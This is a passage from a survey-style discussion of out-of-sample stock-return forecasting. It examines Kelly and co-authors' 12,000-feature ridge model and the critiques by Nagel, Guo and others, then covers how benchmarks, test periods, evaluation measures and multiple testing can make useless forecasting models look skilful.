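The best evidence for the trading explanation is still the finding in *Forecast Agnostic Portfolios* that bets on published predictors made money even in the period before the original samples, but not after publication. Because this test pools all 46 predictors, it can detect an effect far too weak to see in any one of them. Both explanations may therefore be partly right. Most individual results could owe much to luck, while the predictors as a group contained a small amount of real information that investors have since traded on until it was no longer profitable.

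Publication shouldn't remove every kind of predictability, though. If the premium is high in recessions because people fear for their jobs and don't want to hold stocks, learning about the pattern won't make them less afraid. A predictor that tracks this fear could keep working as long as the fear persists. One that tracks mispricing is more vulnerable, because investors who learn about the mispricing have an incentive to trade against it.

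An investor has to decide whether to use a new predictor before there are enough returns to tell a good predictor from a useless one. *Skewness Dispersion and Stock Market Returns* (2026) compares its predictor with Welch and Goyal's variables using data from December 2000 to December 2022, which is too short a period to make that distinction reliably.

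## Does machine learning beat the average?

Most methods that have beaten the historical average do so by estimating fewer coefficients from past returns or by shrinking the ones they estimate. Kelly and colleagues instead recommend a model with far more coefficients than months of data. They argue that nobody knows the true relation between the predictors and the premium, and that only a large, flexible model can come close to it. Kelly advises forecasters to use the largest model they can compute in his slides on this research, *The Virtue of Complexity*.

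### Turning 15 predictors into 12,000

The data are ordinary: 14 of Welch and Goyal's monthly predictors plus last month's market return, from 1926 to 2020. Kelly and his co-authors used them to forecast the American stock market one month ahead:

1. Divide each month's return by the standard deviation of returns over the previous 12 months, and each predictor by its own past standard deviation.
2. Draw 15 random numbers, multiply each predictor by one of them, add up the results and double the total. The sine and cosine of that total are two new predictors, called features. Repeat with new random numbers until there are up to 12,000 features.
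3. Regress returns on the features, using only the last 12 months of data. (Other versions use 60 or 120 months.)
4. Use the forecast as the position in stocks, so that doubling the forecast doubles the position.
5. Move forward one month and return to step 3.

They ran the whole test with 1,000 different sets of random numbers and averaged the results.

A weighted sum of enough sines and cosines can approximate almost any smooth relation. An ordinary regression on the dividend-price ratio can't represent a relation that holds only when interest rates are low, or one that reverses at very high ratios.

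With 12,000 coefficients and 12 months, least squares has infinitely many solutions that fit the data perfectly. Ridge regression chooses among them by penalising large coefficients. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (r_{t+1} - S_t'\beta)^2 + z\sum_i \beta_i^2$$

where $T$ is the number of months, $S_t$ is the list of features, $\beta$ is the list of coefficients and $z$ sets the size of the penalty.

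Suppose we have data for only one past month, with a return of 2 per cent and two features that both equal 1. Coefficients of 5 and −3, 2 and 0, or 1 and 1 all fit this month perfectly. Ridge regression with a tiny penalty gives 1 and 1, because their squares have the smallest sum. If the second feature then falls to zero, the three pairs give forecasts of 5, 2 and 1 per cent, so the ridge forecast is the closest to zero. With 1,000 features instead of two, all equal to 1, each ridge coefficient would be 0.002.

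A huge model can be safer than a medium-sized one. When there are about as many features as months, few sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, and those coefficients may be enormous. With more features, more sets fit perfectly, so ridge regression can find one with smaller coefficients. Forecast errors therefore rise sharply as the number of features approaches the number of months, then fall again as more features are added. Statisticians call this pattern double descent. Kelly and his co-authors proved that, under certain assumptions and with the right penalty, the expected Sharpe ratio keeps rising as the model grows.

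### What the 0.47 measures

The table gives some of their results. The information ratio is like a Sharpe ratio but uses only the abnormal return, the part that the strategy's market exposure doesn't explain. The heavy penalty is $z = 1{,}000$.

| Model | Months of training data | R² against a forecast of zero (per cent) | Sharpe ratio (yearly) | Information ratio (yearly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
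| 15 predictors, almost no penalty | 12 | −9,764 | −0.11 | −0.16 |
| 15 predictors, heavy penalty | 12 | −3.8 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 12,000 features, heavy penalty | 12 | 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 15 predictors, heavy penalty | 120 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 12,000 features, heavy penalty | 120 | 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

The introduction to the working paper describes 0.47 as an improvement over buying and holding the market, but the results report it as the strategy's own Sharpe ratio. The market's Sharpe ratio over almost the same period was 0.51, so the strategy on its own did slightly worse than buying and holding.

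An investor could still have gained by combining the strategy with the market. The squared Sharpe ratio of the best mix is the market's squared Sharpe ratio plus the strategy's squared information ratio. With a market Sharpe ratio of 0.51 and an information ratio of 0.31, the best mix has a Sharpe ratio of about 0.60. That is about 0.09 higher than the market's, provided she knew the right mix in advance.

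With 12 months of data, the penalty matters much more than the features. Adding a heavy penalty to the 15 original predictors raises the Sharpe ratio from −0.11 to 0.46, and replacing them with 12,000 features adds only another 0.01. The large model's worst monthly loss was smaller, though, at 1.2 standard deviations compared with 2.4 for the small model, and it earned a significant abnormal return after controlling for the small model's returns.

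Most of the models they tried had a clearly negative out-of-sample R², because their forecasts swung too widely. The best ones, which used a heavy penalty, scored slightly above zero. But their R² compares the model with a forecast of zero excess return, not with the historical average. The two benchmarks are the same in their theory, because they assume the asset's average excess return is zero. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) also compares random-feature models with a forecast of zero.

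Zero is a much easier benchmark for stocks, which have earned more than bills on average. Because stocks had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.51, always forecasting the true mean would give an R² of about 2.1 per cent against zero, without any market timing. Kelly and his co-authors' best model has an R² of 0.6 per cent against zero, which would be about −1.5 per cent against the true mean. No investor knew the true mean, but an average over many decades would have come close.

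Dividing returns by their recent volatility complicates the comparison further. Even if the premium is constant, the premium divided by volatility rises when markets are calm, so the scaled return is predictable although the unscaled return is not. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, calculates that this alone could produce a monthly R² of about 0.43 per cent. He therefore uses unscaled returns, which lowers the information ratio of the version with almost no penalty from 0.30 to 0.26.

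### A weighted average of recent returns

The dividend-price ratio hardly moves in a year, so it is hard to see how 12 months of data could show its relation to returns. Nagel, whom Kelly and his co-authors thank as the editor of their article, argues that the model doesn't detect any such relation.

His argument starts from a property of every regression of this kind with more features than observations. In the example with one past month, the forecast was that month's return of 2 per cent, multiplied by the share of features that had stayed the same. With 12 past months, the forecast is a weighted average of the 12 returns, though the weights need not add up to one. The weights depend on how closely the features in each past month resemble today's, and the returns do not affect them.

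With thousands of random features, the similarity between two months is approximately

$$e^{-2d^2}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the values of the 15 original predictors in those months. At a distance of 0.5 the similarity is 0.61, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.14. The exact weights also depend on how similar the past months are to one another, and on how the features are scaled.

Most predictors change slowly, so the month most similar to today is usually the latest one. The model therefore gives the most weight to the latest return, and buys more stocks after the market has risen. This is a momentum strategy, which bets that recent gains will continue. When the predictors become more volatile, their values even in recent months are further from today's. If the distance doubles from 0.5 to 1, the similarity falls by more than three quarters, and the model takes a smaller position.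 Nagel calls the result volatility-timed momentum.

With only 12 months of data, the closest match to the current month is nearly always the month before. The method would make more sense with many decades of data, because it could then search the whole record for months with similar dividend yields and interest rates and average the returns that followed.

To check this account, Nagel built a simple imitation. It multiplies the latest return by 12/78, the one before by 11/78 and so on down to 1/78, then divides the sum by the average variance of the predictors over the same 12 months. The imitation had an information ratio of 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the model with 12,000 features and almost no penalty. After he controlled for the imitation's returns, the large model's abnormal return fell by about two thirds and was no longer significant, with a t-statistic of 0.9.

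The imitation also reduced its holdings before recessions. Kelly and his co-authors were impressed that their model did so before 14 of the 15 recessions in their data, and believed it had learned to do this. Nagel attributes it to the predictors, which tend to become more volatile around recessions.

### Returns that reverse

If the model learns from past returns that momentum is profitable, it should stop following momentum when momentum loses money. Nagel tested this by adding artificial shocks to the real returns. A typical shock raised or lowered one month's return by 10 percentage points, then moved each of the next two months' returns by 2 points in the opposite direction, so that good months tended to be followed by bad ones.

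The model kept giving positive weights to recent returns and lost money, with an information ratio of −0.19 (t-statistic −1.8). The simple imitation did worse, with an information ratio of −0.43 (t-statistic −4.1).

The model lost because it kept making the same bet, although the loss is not quite significant at the 5 per cent level. A model that had merely failed to detect the reversals should have earned an abnormal return of about zero.

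Nagel also calculated how much a model could learn from 12 months of data. Twelve observations contain information about at most 12 combinations of the 12,000 coefficients. Under assumptions like those in Kelly and his co-authors' numerical examples, a correctly specified model with 12,000 features would have a yearly Sharpe ratio of only 0.017. Even if returns contained no noise, the ratio would be about 0.10, far less than the model seemed to achieve.

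This calculation spreads the predictability evenly over all 12,000 features. If the true relation were simpler, a forecaster might learn more of it from 12 months of data but would have less need for such a large model. Nagel accepts that large models can be useful in principle. He objects only to the idea that they can find substantial predictability in a year or a few years of market returns.

### Other objections

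*Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans* (Brown, 2025) reports that at least six papers had challenged the findings by August 2025. In 2023, Jonathan Berk pointed out that the published Sharpe ratios are averages over 1,000 sets of random numbers. An investor can't earn an average of Sharpe ratios, though she could average the forecasts and trade on the result.

Daniel Buncic did average the forecasts first, and also added an intercept to the regression. The advantage of larger models then disappeared, and linear models with only the 15 original predictors did substantially better. Álvaro Cartea, Qi Jin and Yuantao Shi studied predictors measured with error. In their theory, these errors can make the Sharpe ratio fall as the model grows. The ratio did fall in their experiments when they added enough noise to the real predictors.

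*High-Dimensional Learning in Finance* (Fallahgoul, 2025) derives a lower limit on the data needed for reliable learning. With 12,000 features and a true R² of 2 to 3 per cent, a forecaster would need more than 25 to 30 years of data. Even small models would need decades, mainly because the signal is weak. The limit concerns what a method can guarantee, so a model trained on 12 months of data could still succeed by luck, but it is unlikely to have succeeded by learning a complicated relation.

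### Kelly and Malamud's reply

Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that these challenges have "little bearing" on their theory or their evidence. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity (its number of features) from its effective complexity, which also depends on how strongly the regression restrains the coefficients. A model with 12,000 features can therefore be much less flexible than one would expect from that number. Yang's (2025) lecture slides from Seoul National University, *Virtue of Complexity*, summarise their answers to three of the critics.

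They left out the intercept to stop the model from simply following momentum. When they include one, the model's returns are highly correlated with those of a momentum strategy. They also point out that averaging the forecasts of many small random models produces a large model, so Buncic's simple models are not really simple. They find that simple models can have higher Sharpe ratios but do much worse on other measures, including the information ratio.

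They reply to Cartea, Jin and Shi that enough noise will ruin any model. They regard the measurement-error theory as a special case of their own, and say that results from data with artificial noise contradict those from the real data.

To answer Nagel, they tested fake predictors that were as persistent as the real ones but unrelated to returns. If persistence alone produced the profits, the fake predictors should have worked too, but the predictive power disappeared. They also consider the reversal test unfair because Nagel changed the returns but not the predictors, so the model could no longer find the relation between them. Finally, they describe his imitation as a distillation, a simple summary of what the large model does. Someone who has seen the model's positions can copy them with a simple rule, but that doesn't mean anyone would have chosen the rule beforehand.

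The point about distillation is a good one. Nagel designed his rule after studying the model, and momentum in the whole market, unlike momentum in individual stocks, is not a well-known source of profit. But the point doesn't rebut the claim that the model would have followed this rule whatever the returns had been.

The argument about reversals is less convincing. Last month's return is one of the 15 predictors, so the model had some information about the new pattern. And if the artificial shocks had only hidden the relation between predictors and returns, the model should have merely stopped making money, but it started losing money.

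The test with fake predictors is harder to interpret. Nagel notes that Kelly and Malamud gave them constant volatility, which removes the volatility timing along with any real signal. He made his own by randomly reversing the sign of each surprise in the real predictors, which preserves the changes in their volatility. These predictors produced an information ratio of 0.23, almost as high as the 0.26 from the real ones. Together, the two tests suggest that the model's performance depends on how volatile the predictors are, but hardly on whether they rose or fell. Volatility is real information, so the profits may not have been pure luck. But a flexible model of dividends and interest rates was supposed to find a different kind of information, and the model responds to volatility in much the same way regardless of past returns.

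### Adding an intercept

Guo, Huang, Li and Yu put the intercept back in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*. The forecast then has two parts:

$$\hat r_{t+1} = \bar r_{12} + (S_t - \bar S)'\hat\beta$$

The first part, $\bar r_{12}$, is the average return over the last 12 months. The second adjusts it according to how far today's features are from their 12-month averages. The penalty applies only to the coefficients in $\hat\beta$. As the penalty grows, the adjustment shrinks towards zero, so the forecast approaches the 12-month average. Guo and his co-authors proved that if the features have no predictive value, the best penalty is infinite.

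The table compares the strategies with 12 months of training data and the same heavy penalty as before. The t-statistics are for the abnormal return over the whole period.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, 1931–74 | Sharpe ratio, 1975–2020 | Sharpe ratio, 1931–2020 | t-statistic, allowing for the market | t-statistic, also allowing for the 12-month average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 | | |
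| 12-month average | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 2.70 | |
| Model with an intercept | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 2.91 | 1.16 |
| Model without an intercept | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 3.02 | 1.81 |
| Adjustment only | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 1.15 | 1.14 |

With an intercept, the model has a Sharpe ratio of 0.45, compared with 0.43 for the 12-month average and 0.51 for the market. Its returns have a 0.97 correlation with those of the 12-month average. Its abnormal return is clearly significant when controlling for the market alone, but not when also controlling for the 12-month average.

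The last row comes from a regression with no intercept, using features that have a mean of zero within each window. The coefficients are exactly the same as in the model with an intercept, but the forecast leaves out $\bar r_{12}$, so the row shows what the 12,000 features contribute by themselves. Using them alone gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.12 over the whole period and zero after 1975.

The evidence against the original model, which has no intercept, is weaker. Its returns have a correlation of only 0.50 with those of the 12-month average, and its abnormal return is still significant at the 10 per cent level after controlling for the average. Guo and his co-authors think that omitting the intercept forces the features to reproduce the average indirectly. Kelly and Malamud justify the omission partly by noting that the mean monthly return is close to zero, at 0.007. But the regressions use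 returns divided by volatility, whose mean is 0.16, with a t-statistic of 5.

Guo and his co-authors also used the data to set the penalty each month. They estimated the model on the first 11 months of the window and kept the penalty that gave the best forecast of the twelfth. In 48 per cent of months, this was the largest penalty they allowed, which practically removes the features. A single month is a very noisy guide to the best penalty, so this is modest evidence. The resulting strategy again earned no significant abnormal return beyond the 12-month average.

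The features did best with a 120-month window and a small penalty. The abnormal return was then significant at the 5 per cent level over the full period, even after allowing for the window's average. It was not significant in either half of the period, and it was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level when the penalty was chosen from the data.

### Which average?

Guo and his co-authors call their benchmark the historical average, but it covers only the last 12 months. Campbell and Thompson's average goes back to 1871 and hardly changes from month to month. The 12-month average changes a great deal, and an investor who follows it buys more stocks after a good year and fewer after a bad one. Following it is therefore a momentum strategy, and before 1975 this strategy earned a highly significant abnormal return, with a t-statistic of 3.0. Saying that the model adds nothing to this average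 is very close to Nagel's conclusion that the model follows momentum.

The 12-month average is also a poor forecast, with a mean squared error about 8 per cent higher than the true mean's. The model with an intercept has an R² of about zero against the 12-month average, so its R² against a good long-run average would be about −8 per cent. The approximate figures below put the benchmarks on one scale, with the true mean's mean squared error set at 100.

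| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| True mean | 100 |
| Zero | 102.2 |
| 12-month average | 108.3 |
| Original model, 12,000 features and a heavy penalty | 101.6 |
| Model with an intercept | about 108 |

So none of these models beats the kind of average that Campbell and Thompson used. Until the 1970s, an investor could still have made money with some of them, partly because a forecast can be profitable without being more accurate than the average, and partly because momentum in the market happened to be profitable.

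After 1975 there is little sign of a gain. The model with an intercept had a Sharpe ratio of 0.35, compared with 0.56 for buying and holding, and its abnormal return had a t-statistic of 0.9. For Nagel's imitation, Guo and his co-authors report a Sharpe ratio of 0.19 and a t-statistic of zero. The original model did a little better, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.39 and a t-statistic of 1.3. Kelly and his co-authors had also noticed that their model's information ratio was about half as large in the later period. A true information ratio of 0.2 would produce an average t-statistic of only about 1.4 over 46 years, so these results don't rule out a small remaining gain, though they give an investor little reason to count on one.

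### Ranking stocks instead of forecasting the market

Machine learning may do better at predicting which stocks will beat others. Suppose a model ranks company A above company B. The ranking is right if A returns 12 per cent and B returns 8, and also if they return −8 and −12. An investor who buys A and shorts B earns 4 per cent either way. Success at ranking is therefore no evidence that a model can forecast the equity premium.

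A researcher who ranks stocks also has much more data than one who forecasts the market, because each month provides thousands of individual stock returns but only one market return. The individual returns are not independent, since stocks in the same industry tend to move together, but they still contain far more information about differences between stocks than the market return does.

Kelly's slides report that larger models outperform smaller ones in several other markets, including bonds, commodities and currencies, and in pricing individual American stocks. The study of individual stocks uses 130 company characteristics, such as size and profitability, with returns from 1963 to 2021. Nagel finds the study's results more believable when the model is trained on a long period. The model's Sharpe ratio was substantially higher with 360 months of data than with 12, as one would expect if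 it were learning something, whereas for the whole market the 12-month version did better than the longer ones. Nagel suspects that the stock-level model also behaves like momentum with only 12 months of data, because the closest match to a company today is usually the same company a month ago.

### Models that may already know the answer

A pretrained model's coefficients have already been estimated on a large body of other data. Some of these models are trained on many different time series and can forecast a new one without further training. Language models are trained on enormous amounts of text, and a researcher can use one to classify a piece of news as good or bad for a company. Pretraining could help predict the equity premium because the investor no longer has to estimate thousands of coefficients from a short record of returns.

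It also makes a valid test much harder. Suppose a researcher gives a language model the newspapers of September 2008 and asks it to forecast October's return. If the model's training text runs to 2025, it includes many accounts of the crash that followed, so the coefficients contain later information even though the researcher supplied only September's news. Walk-forward evaluation normally prevents this, but re-estimating a large language model at every date is rarely practical.

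Time-series models have a similar problem. Leaving the S&P 500 out of the training data isn't enough if the data include British or German share prices, because those markets fell at the same time as the American one. The consumption-wealth variable did well with just two coefficients estimated from later data, and a pretrained model may have billions of them.

The safest test uses only returns from after the model's training data ends, but for market-wide forecasts this leaves very few observations. With two years of monthly returns and a true R² of 0.4 per cent, even a perfect model would have about a 44 per cent chance of doing worse than the historical average. Rankings of individual stocks provide thousands of outcomes in the same two years, so this test can detect a useful ranking much sooner than a useful forecast of the premium.

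## How should a forecasting model be judged?

Much of the argument over Kelly and his co-authors' model was about how to test it. The model narrowly beat a forecast of zero but would have lost to a long-run average. Anyone who tests a forecasting model has to choose a benchmark, a test period, a measure of success and a trading rule, and each choice can make a useless model look good. Recent tests in other markets show how this happens.

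### No change or the average change?

The ordinary R² compares a forecast with the average of the series itself. This is a poor comparison for prices and exchange rates, which can move far from their averages. Suppose a currency rises from 1.30 to 1.40 dollars over a year. A forecast that copies the previous day's rate will usually miss by less than a cent, while the year's average misses by several cents in January and December. The copied forecast therefore has an R² close to one, even though it never predicts a change.

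*Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals* (2026) reports machine-learning models with an out-of-sample R² between 84 and 92 per cent, but none beat the forecast that the exchange rate would not change. In *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (2026), four other machine-learning models of the same exchange rate also failed to beat the no-change forecast.

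The no-change forecast is the best forecast for a random walk, a series whose next change is unpredictable and zero on average. It has been the standard benchmark for exchange rates since 1983, when Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff found that it was more accurate than models based on economic conditions.

For stocks, the historical average is a better benchmark than zero. If the true average change is $m$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma$, a forecast of zero adds $m^2$ to the mean squared error, and an average estimated from $n$ past periods adds about $\sigma^2/n$. The average is therefore better once

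$$n > \frac{\sigma^2}{m^2}$$

With the yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.374 that Campbell and Thompson report for stocks, the historical average needs about seven years of data before it can be expected to predict excess returns better than a forecast of zero. For a currency that rises by an average of 1 per cent a year with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, it needs 100 years of data to beat a no-change forecast. Most major currencies have floated only since the early 1970s, so for them the no-change forecast is usually harder to beat than the historical average.

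In *Virtue or Mirage?*, Kilic (2026) tested the 12,000-feature model on eight currencies against the US dollar. One set of predictors was similar to Meese and Rogoff's and included money growth, interest rates, inflation and output. The other came from the Taylor rule, which describes how central banks set interest rates in response to inflation and the state of the economy.

With the Taylor-rule predictors and 12 months of training data, the large model forecast every currency less accurately than a no-change forecast did, with an R² against no change of between −1.6 and −7.7 per cent. Its mean squared error was still 81 to 97 per cent lower than an ordinary regression's, because the regression was far worse, with an R² of between −449 and −2,866 per cent. A comparison with the regression alone could therefore have made the large model look very successful.

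With 60 months of data, the large model beat a forecast of no change for the Australian dollar, the Swiss franc and the Japanese yen, with R² values of 1.1, 0.7 and 1.5 per cent. The same three currencies did best with 120 months. The average R² across all eight currencies was close to zero in both cases. The other set of predictors produced no clear gain for any currency. Kilic concluded that these predictors contain too little information for a large model to exploit.

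### A benchmark for volatility

Other series need a naive forecast that changes from day to day. Realised variance measures how turbulent a day was by adding up the squared returns over short intervals. *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (Pollok, 2022) uses five-minute returns, and an American trading day has 78 of them. If each were 0.1 per cent up or down, the realised variance would be 0.78 in squared percentage points, equivalent to a daily volatility of about 0.9 per cent.

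Turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days. The average of all past variances is therefore too easy to beat, because it ignores a crisis that everyone can see. Yesterday's variance is a better guide, but it gives too much weight to one unusual day. The usual benchmark, the heterogeneous autoregressive model (HAR), combines three averages:

$$RV_{t+1} = a + b_d\,RV_t + b_w\,RV_t^{\text{week}} + b_m\,RV_t^{\text{month}} + e_{t+1}$$

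Here $RV_t$ is today's realised variance, and the next two terms use its averages over the past week and month. The model has only four coefficients, and daily data provide thousands of observations for estimating them.

Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, forecast the logarithm of the volatility of an S&P 500 fund. A machine-learning regression using the HAR averages and 20 days of past returns had an out-of-sample R² of 21.1 per cent, which would be very high for stock returns, but HAR alone did better, at 23.8 per cent. Pollok forecast the variance of companies in the S&P 500 from 1993 to 2019 and also found it hard to clearly beat the standard models.

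Even HAR can be too easy a benchmark. In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, Upadhyay (2026) tested pretrained models on Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 futures. One model forecast the Nasdaq contract's five-minute volatility with a loss 2.9 per cent lower than HAR's. But Upadhyay had scaled the model's inputs by a weighted average of recent squared returns, and that average, used alone as a forecast, had a loss 4.5 per cent lower than HAR's, so the model was slightly less accurate than a forecast it had been given. A good benchmark for any model therefore includes the simple forecasts contained in its inputs.

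### One good half-year

The next choice is the test period. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Bond Panel Learning for Next-Day Price Forecasting of Chinese Convertible Bonds*, trained two neural networks to predict next-day prices of convertible bonds, which the owner can exchange for shares in the company. They re-estimated the networks before each half-year. The table gives R², in per cent, against the no-change forecast.

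| Test period | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| January–June 2025 | −0.35 | −0.42 |
| July–December 2025 | −0.78 | −2.38 |

A paper written at the end of 2024 could have reported that both networks beat the benchmark. But neither gain was statistically significant, and both disappeared in the next six months.

The sample is effectively smaller than the number of forecasts. Zhong and colleagues' main test, which covers the same 18 months, has 29,514 forecasts for 90 bonds but only 367 trading days. Bonds tend to rise and fall together, so 90 successful forecasts on one day may have a single cause. Zhong and colleagues allowed for this by grouping the errors by date before testing for significance.

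A few bonds can affect the overall result as much as a few months can. The small network beat the no-change forecast for 50 of the 90 bonds but lost overall. Five very volatile bonds accounted for 74.4 per cent of the extra squared error on the bonds where it lost. One of them traded between 84 and 343 yuan and moved by as much as 50 yuan in a day. Without these five, the published totals imply an R² of about 0.2 per cent in the network's favour. But nobody could have known beforehand which five to leave out, and a user of the network would have suffered the losses. Welch and Goyal found the reverse for the oil shock, when a short episode made several models look successful overall.

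*Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) measures how steady a model's advantage is by treating the difference between two forecasts' losses as an investment return. The average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences gives a Sharpe ratio for the forecast. If the differences are unrelated over time, this ratio is the Diebold-Mariano statistic apart from scaling. Another measure is the maximum drawdown, the largest fall from an earlier peak in the cumulative error plot that Welch and Goyal used.

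Suppose one model reduces the squared error by 4 in each of five years. A second reduces it by 40 in the first year and raises it by 5 in each of the other four. Both have an average gain of 4, but the first has no drawdown and the second has a drawdown of 20. When Goulet Coulombe compared forecasts of American economic growth one quarter ahead, several machine-learning models reduced the average squared error more than professional forecasters did, but the professionals' gains were much more reliable because their bad quarters were less bad.

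### A measure that rewards mean reversion

In Upadhyay's main test, five pretrained models forecast returns 5 to 120 minutes ahead. To avoid choosing a method after seeing the results, Upadhyay fixed the plan in advance and opened the main test data, from January 2025 to spring 2026, only once. The record of the plan is a time-stamped file on Upadhyay's own computer, which is weaker evidence than an entry in an independent registry.

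The test covered 160 combinations of model, input format, horizon and market. None beat the no-change forecast, and the best had a mean absolute error 0.7 per cent higher.

Some of the forecasts would have looked good if judged by rank correlation, a common measure of whether larger forecasts are followed by larger returns. Upadhyay calculated it for each day and averaged the results. On earlier data, a pretrained financial model called Kronos scored 0.19 at 30 minutes. But its mean absolute error was 72 per cent higher than that of the no-change forecast, and the correlation was slightly negative when Upadhyay ranked the forecasts from all days together.

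The daily measure rewards any rule that predicts prices will return to their recent average, even if prices follow a random walk. Suppose a price moves twice a day, and each move is equally likely to be up or down by one dollar. Before each move, we make a forecast, predicting a larger rise when the price is lower. The table shows the four possible days.

| First move | Second move | Price is lower before | Better move | Ranking |
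|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | First move | Neither | Tie |
| Up | Down | First move | First | Right |
| Down | Up | Second move | Second | Right |
| Down | Down | Second move | Neither | Tie |

The rule is never wrong, although both moves are pure chance. It ranks the two forecasts correctly only because the first move determines which of the two prices is lower. A trader deciding before the first move can't know which price will be lower, so she can't profit from the ranking.

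Upadhyay tried a similar rule on the real data, forecasting that the price would return to its average from the previous 400 minutes. The rule scored 0.35 at 30 minutes and 0.60 at 120. Upadhyay then gave every one-minute return a random sign, which removes any predictable direction but keeps the volatility. The rule still scored 0.33 and 0.58, so nearly all of its apparent skill came from the measure. Kronos scored lower than the rule did on these randomised data.

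A poor result may also come from a test that is too weak to detect skill. Upadhyay created artificial prices in which each one-minute return was more likely than not to have the same sign as the one before. Even a forecaster who knew the pattern usually failed to show a significant gain unless the chance of repetition was above about 60 per cent. The 160 failures are therefore good evidence against large skill, but they can't rule out a small advantage.

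### How many models did the researcher try?

A researcher who tries enough useless signals will find one that seems to work. If ten independent useless signals are each tested at the 5 per cent significance level, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 per cent. Nikolopoulos simulated this search on random returns, picked the best signal and then tested it on later data. The t-statistics in the table are absolute values.

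| Useless signals tried | Winner's average t-statistic, selection data | Winner's average t-statistic, later data | Winner looks significant in selection data (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 1.90 | 0.81 | 40.2 |
| 100 | 2.79 | 0.82 | 99.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.48 | 0.80 | 100.0 |

If a researcher tries many useless signals, the one that best fits the past will be as useless as the rest on later data. Testing on later data therefore guards against choosing a signal that fit by chance, but only if the researcher doesn't try another signal after seeing the results, as Inoue and Kilian warned.

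The simplest correction for multiple testing is to multiply each p-value by the number of tests. Kilic's result for the yen with 60 months of data has a p-value of about 0.25 per cent, or 2 per cent after allowing for eight currencies, so it remains significant at the 5 per cent level. The Australian dollar's p-value rises from about 1.2 to 10 per cent, and the Swiss franc's is higher still.

It can be hard to say how many independent tests a researcher has effectively run. Nikolopoulos tuned a machine-learning model by trying 400 settings on random data. The results were so similar that, by a measure based on their correlations, they amounted to about three independent attempts. The best setting still looked significant 88 per cent of the time, much more often than the best of three independent attempts would.

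Selection can also happen before the researcher compares any models. Gogas (2026), in *4Cast Lab*, generated 80 observations of 120 predictors that were pure noise. When Gogas chose the best predictors using all 80 observations before dividing the data to test the model, the model appeared to rank 77 per cent of pairs correctly. When Gogas chose the predictors again within each division of the data, the figure fell to 42 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

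Gogas also compared several rules for declaring success. Each simulated data set had 300 months, with the last 60 used to test ten models. The table gives the percentage of data sets with a success under each rule. In the first two columns, the target is a random walk, so every success is false. In the last two, a predictor explains 5 or 30 per cent of the variance of the monthly change.

| Rule | Random walk, unrelated predictors | Random walk, random-walk predictors | Weak signal | Strong signal |
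|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary R² of at least 50 per cent | 92 | 95 | 100 | 99 |
| Best model on the test data beats no change | 32 | 32 | 49 | 87 |
| Model chosen on earlier data beats no change | 25 | 21 | 41 | 81 |
| The same, with a significant Diebold-Mariano test | 0 | 1 | 5 | 36 |

The strictest rule almost eliminates false successes, but it also misses most real ones. The "weak" signal here is about ten times as strong as a good monthly predictor of stock returns. An investor who knew the coefficients of a predictor with an R² of 0.5 per cent would pass this test only about one time in 20 with 60 months of data, according to the formula for the true model's advantage. Failing this test is therefore weak evidence that a predictor is useless.

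Gogas's example with real data shows how tempting it is to choose a model after seeing the test results. The test period for forecasts of American unemployment included April 2020, when the rate jumped from 4.4 to 14.8 per cent. At a 12-month horizon, one of the ten models had an error 19 per cent lower than that of the no-change forecast. But the model that had done best on the earlier data did worse than the no-change forecast, and a test that allowed for the choice among all ten models gave a p-value of 0.12.

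### Fake data with nothing to predict

Corrections for multiple tests are less useful when nobody knows how many choices went into a model. Nikolopoulos proposes testing the whole procedure on placebo data, which are artificial returns that contain no opportunity for profit:

1. Fix every step of the procedure, including how it cleans the data, chooses predictors, tunes the model and trades.
2. Generate many artificial histories in which nobody can predict the average return. Keep realistic features of the market, such as long spells of high volatility.
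3. Run the whole procedure on each history. If it normally tries 100 models, it must try 100 here too.
4. Compare the result on real data with the results on the fake data. If the procedure often makes large profits on the fake data, it has a fault, and similar profits on real data are no evidence of skill.

Different placebos expose different faults. One of Nikolopoulos's placebos uses an asset whose underlying value is unpredictable but whose recorded price bounces between what buyers pay and what sellers receive. A faulty simulation counts each bounce as a profitable reversal, although a real trader would have to buy at the higher price and sell at the lower one.

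Nikolopoulos applied the method to a deep-learning strategy for an S&P 500 fund. The strategy traded on 69 per cent of calm days and 89 per cent of turbulent ones. On placebo data it traded on 69 and 79 per cent, so volatility alone explained much of a pattern that could be mistaken for skill at finding opportunities in volatile markets. After 2015 the strategy earned only 0.39 per cent a year more than its market exposure would explain, which was far from statistically significant.

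Nikolopoulos's other two case studies are less damning than the paper's abstract suggests. A strategy that chose among 25 portfolios of American stocks still had a significant return after adjusting for three common sources of risk. In the volatility example, shuffling the dates during validation raised the machine-learning regression's R² only from 21.1 to 21.2 per cent, though it should have made the model look better than it was.

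Placebo data, such as fake predictors, have to keep the features of the market that affect the test's result. Kelly and Malamud's fake predictors and Nagel's gave opposite results because only Nagel's had changing volatility.

### A fair trading comparison

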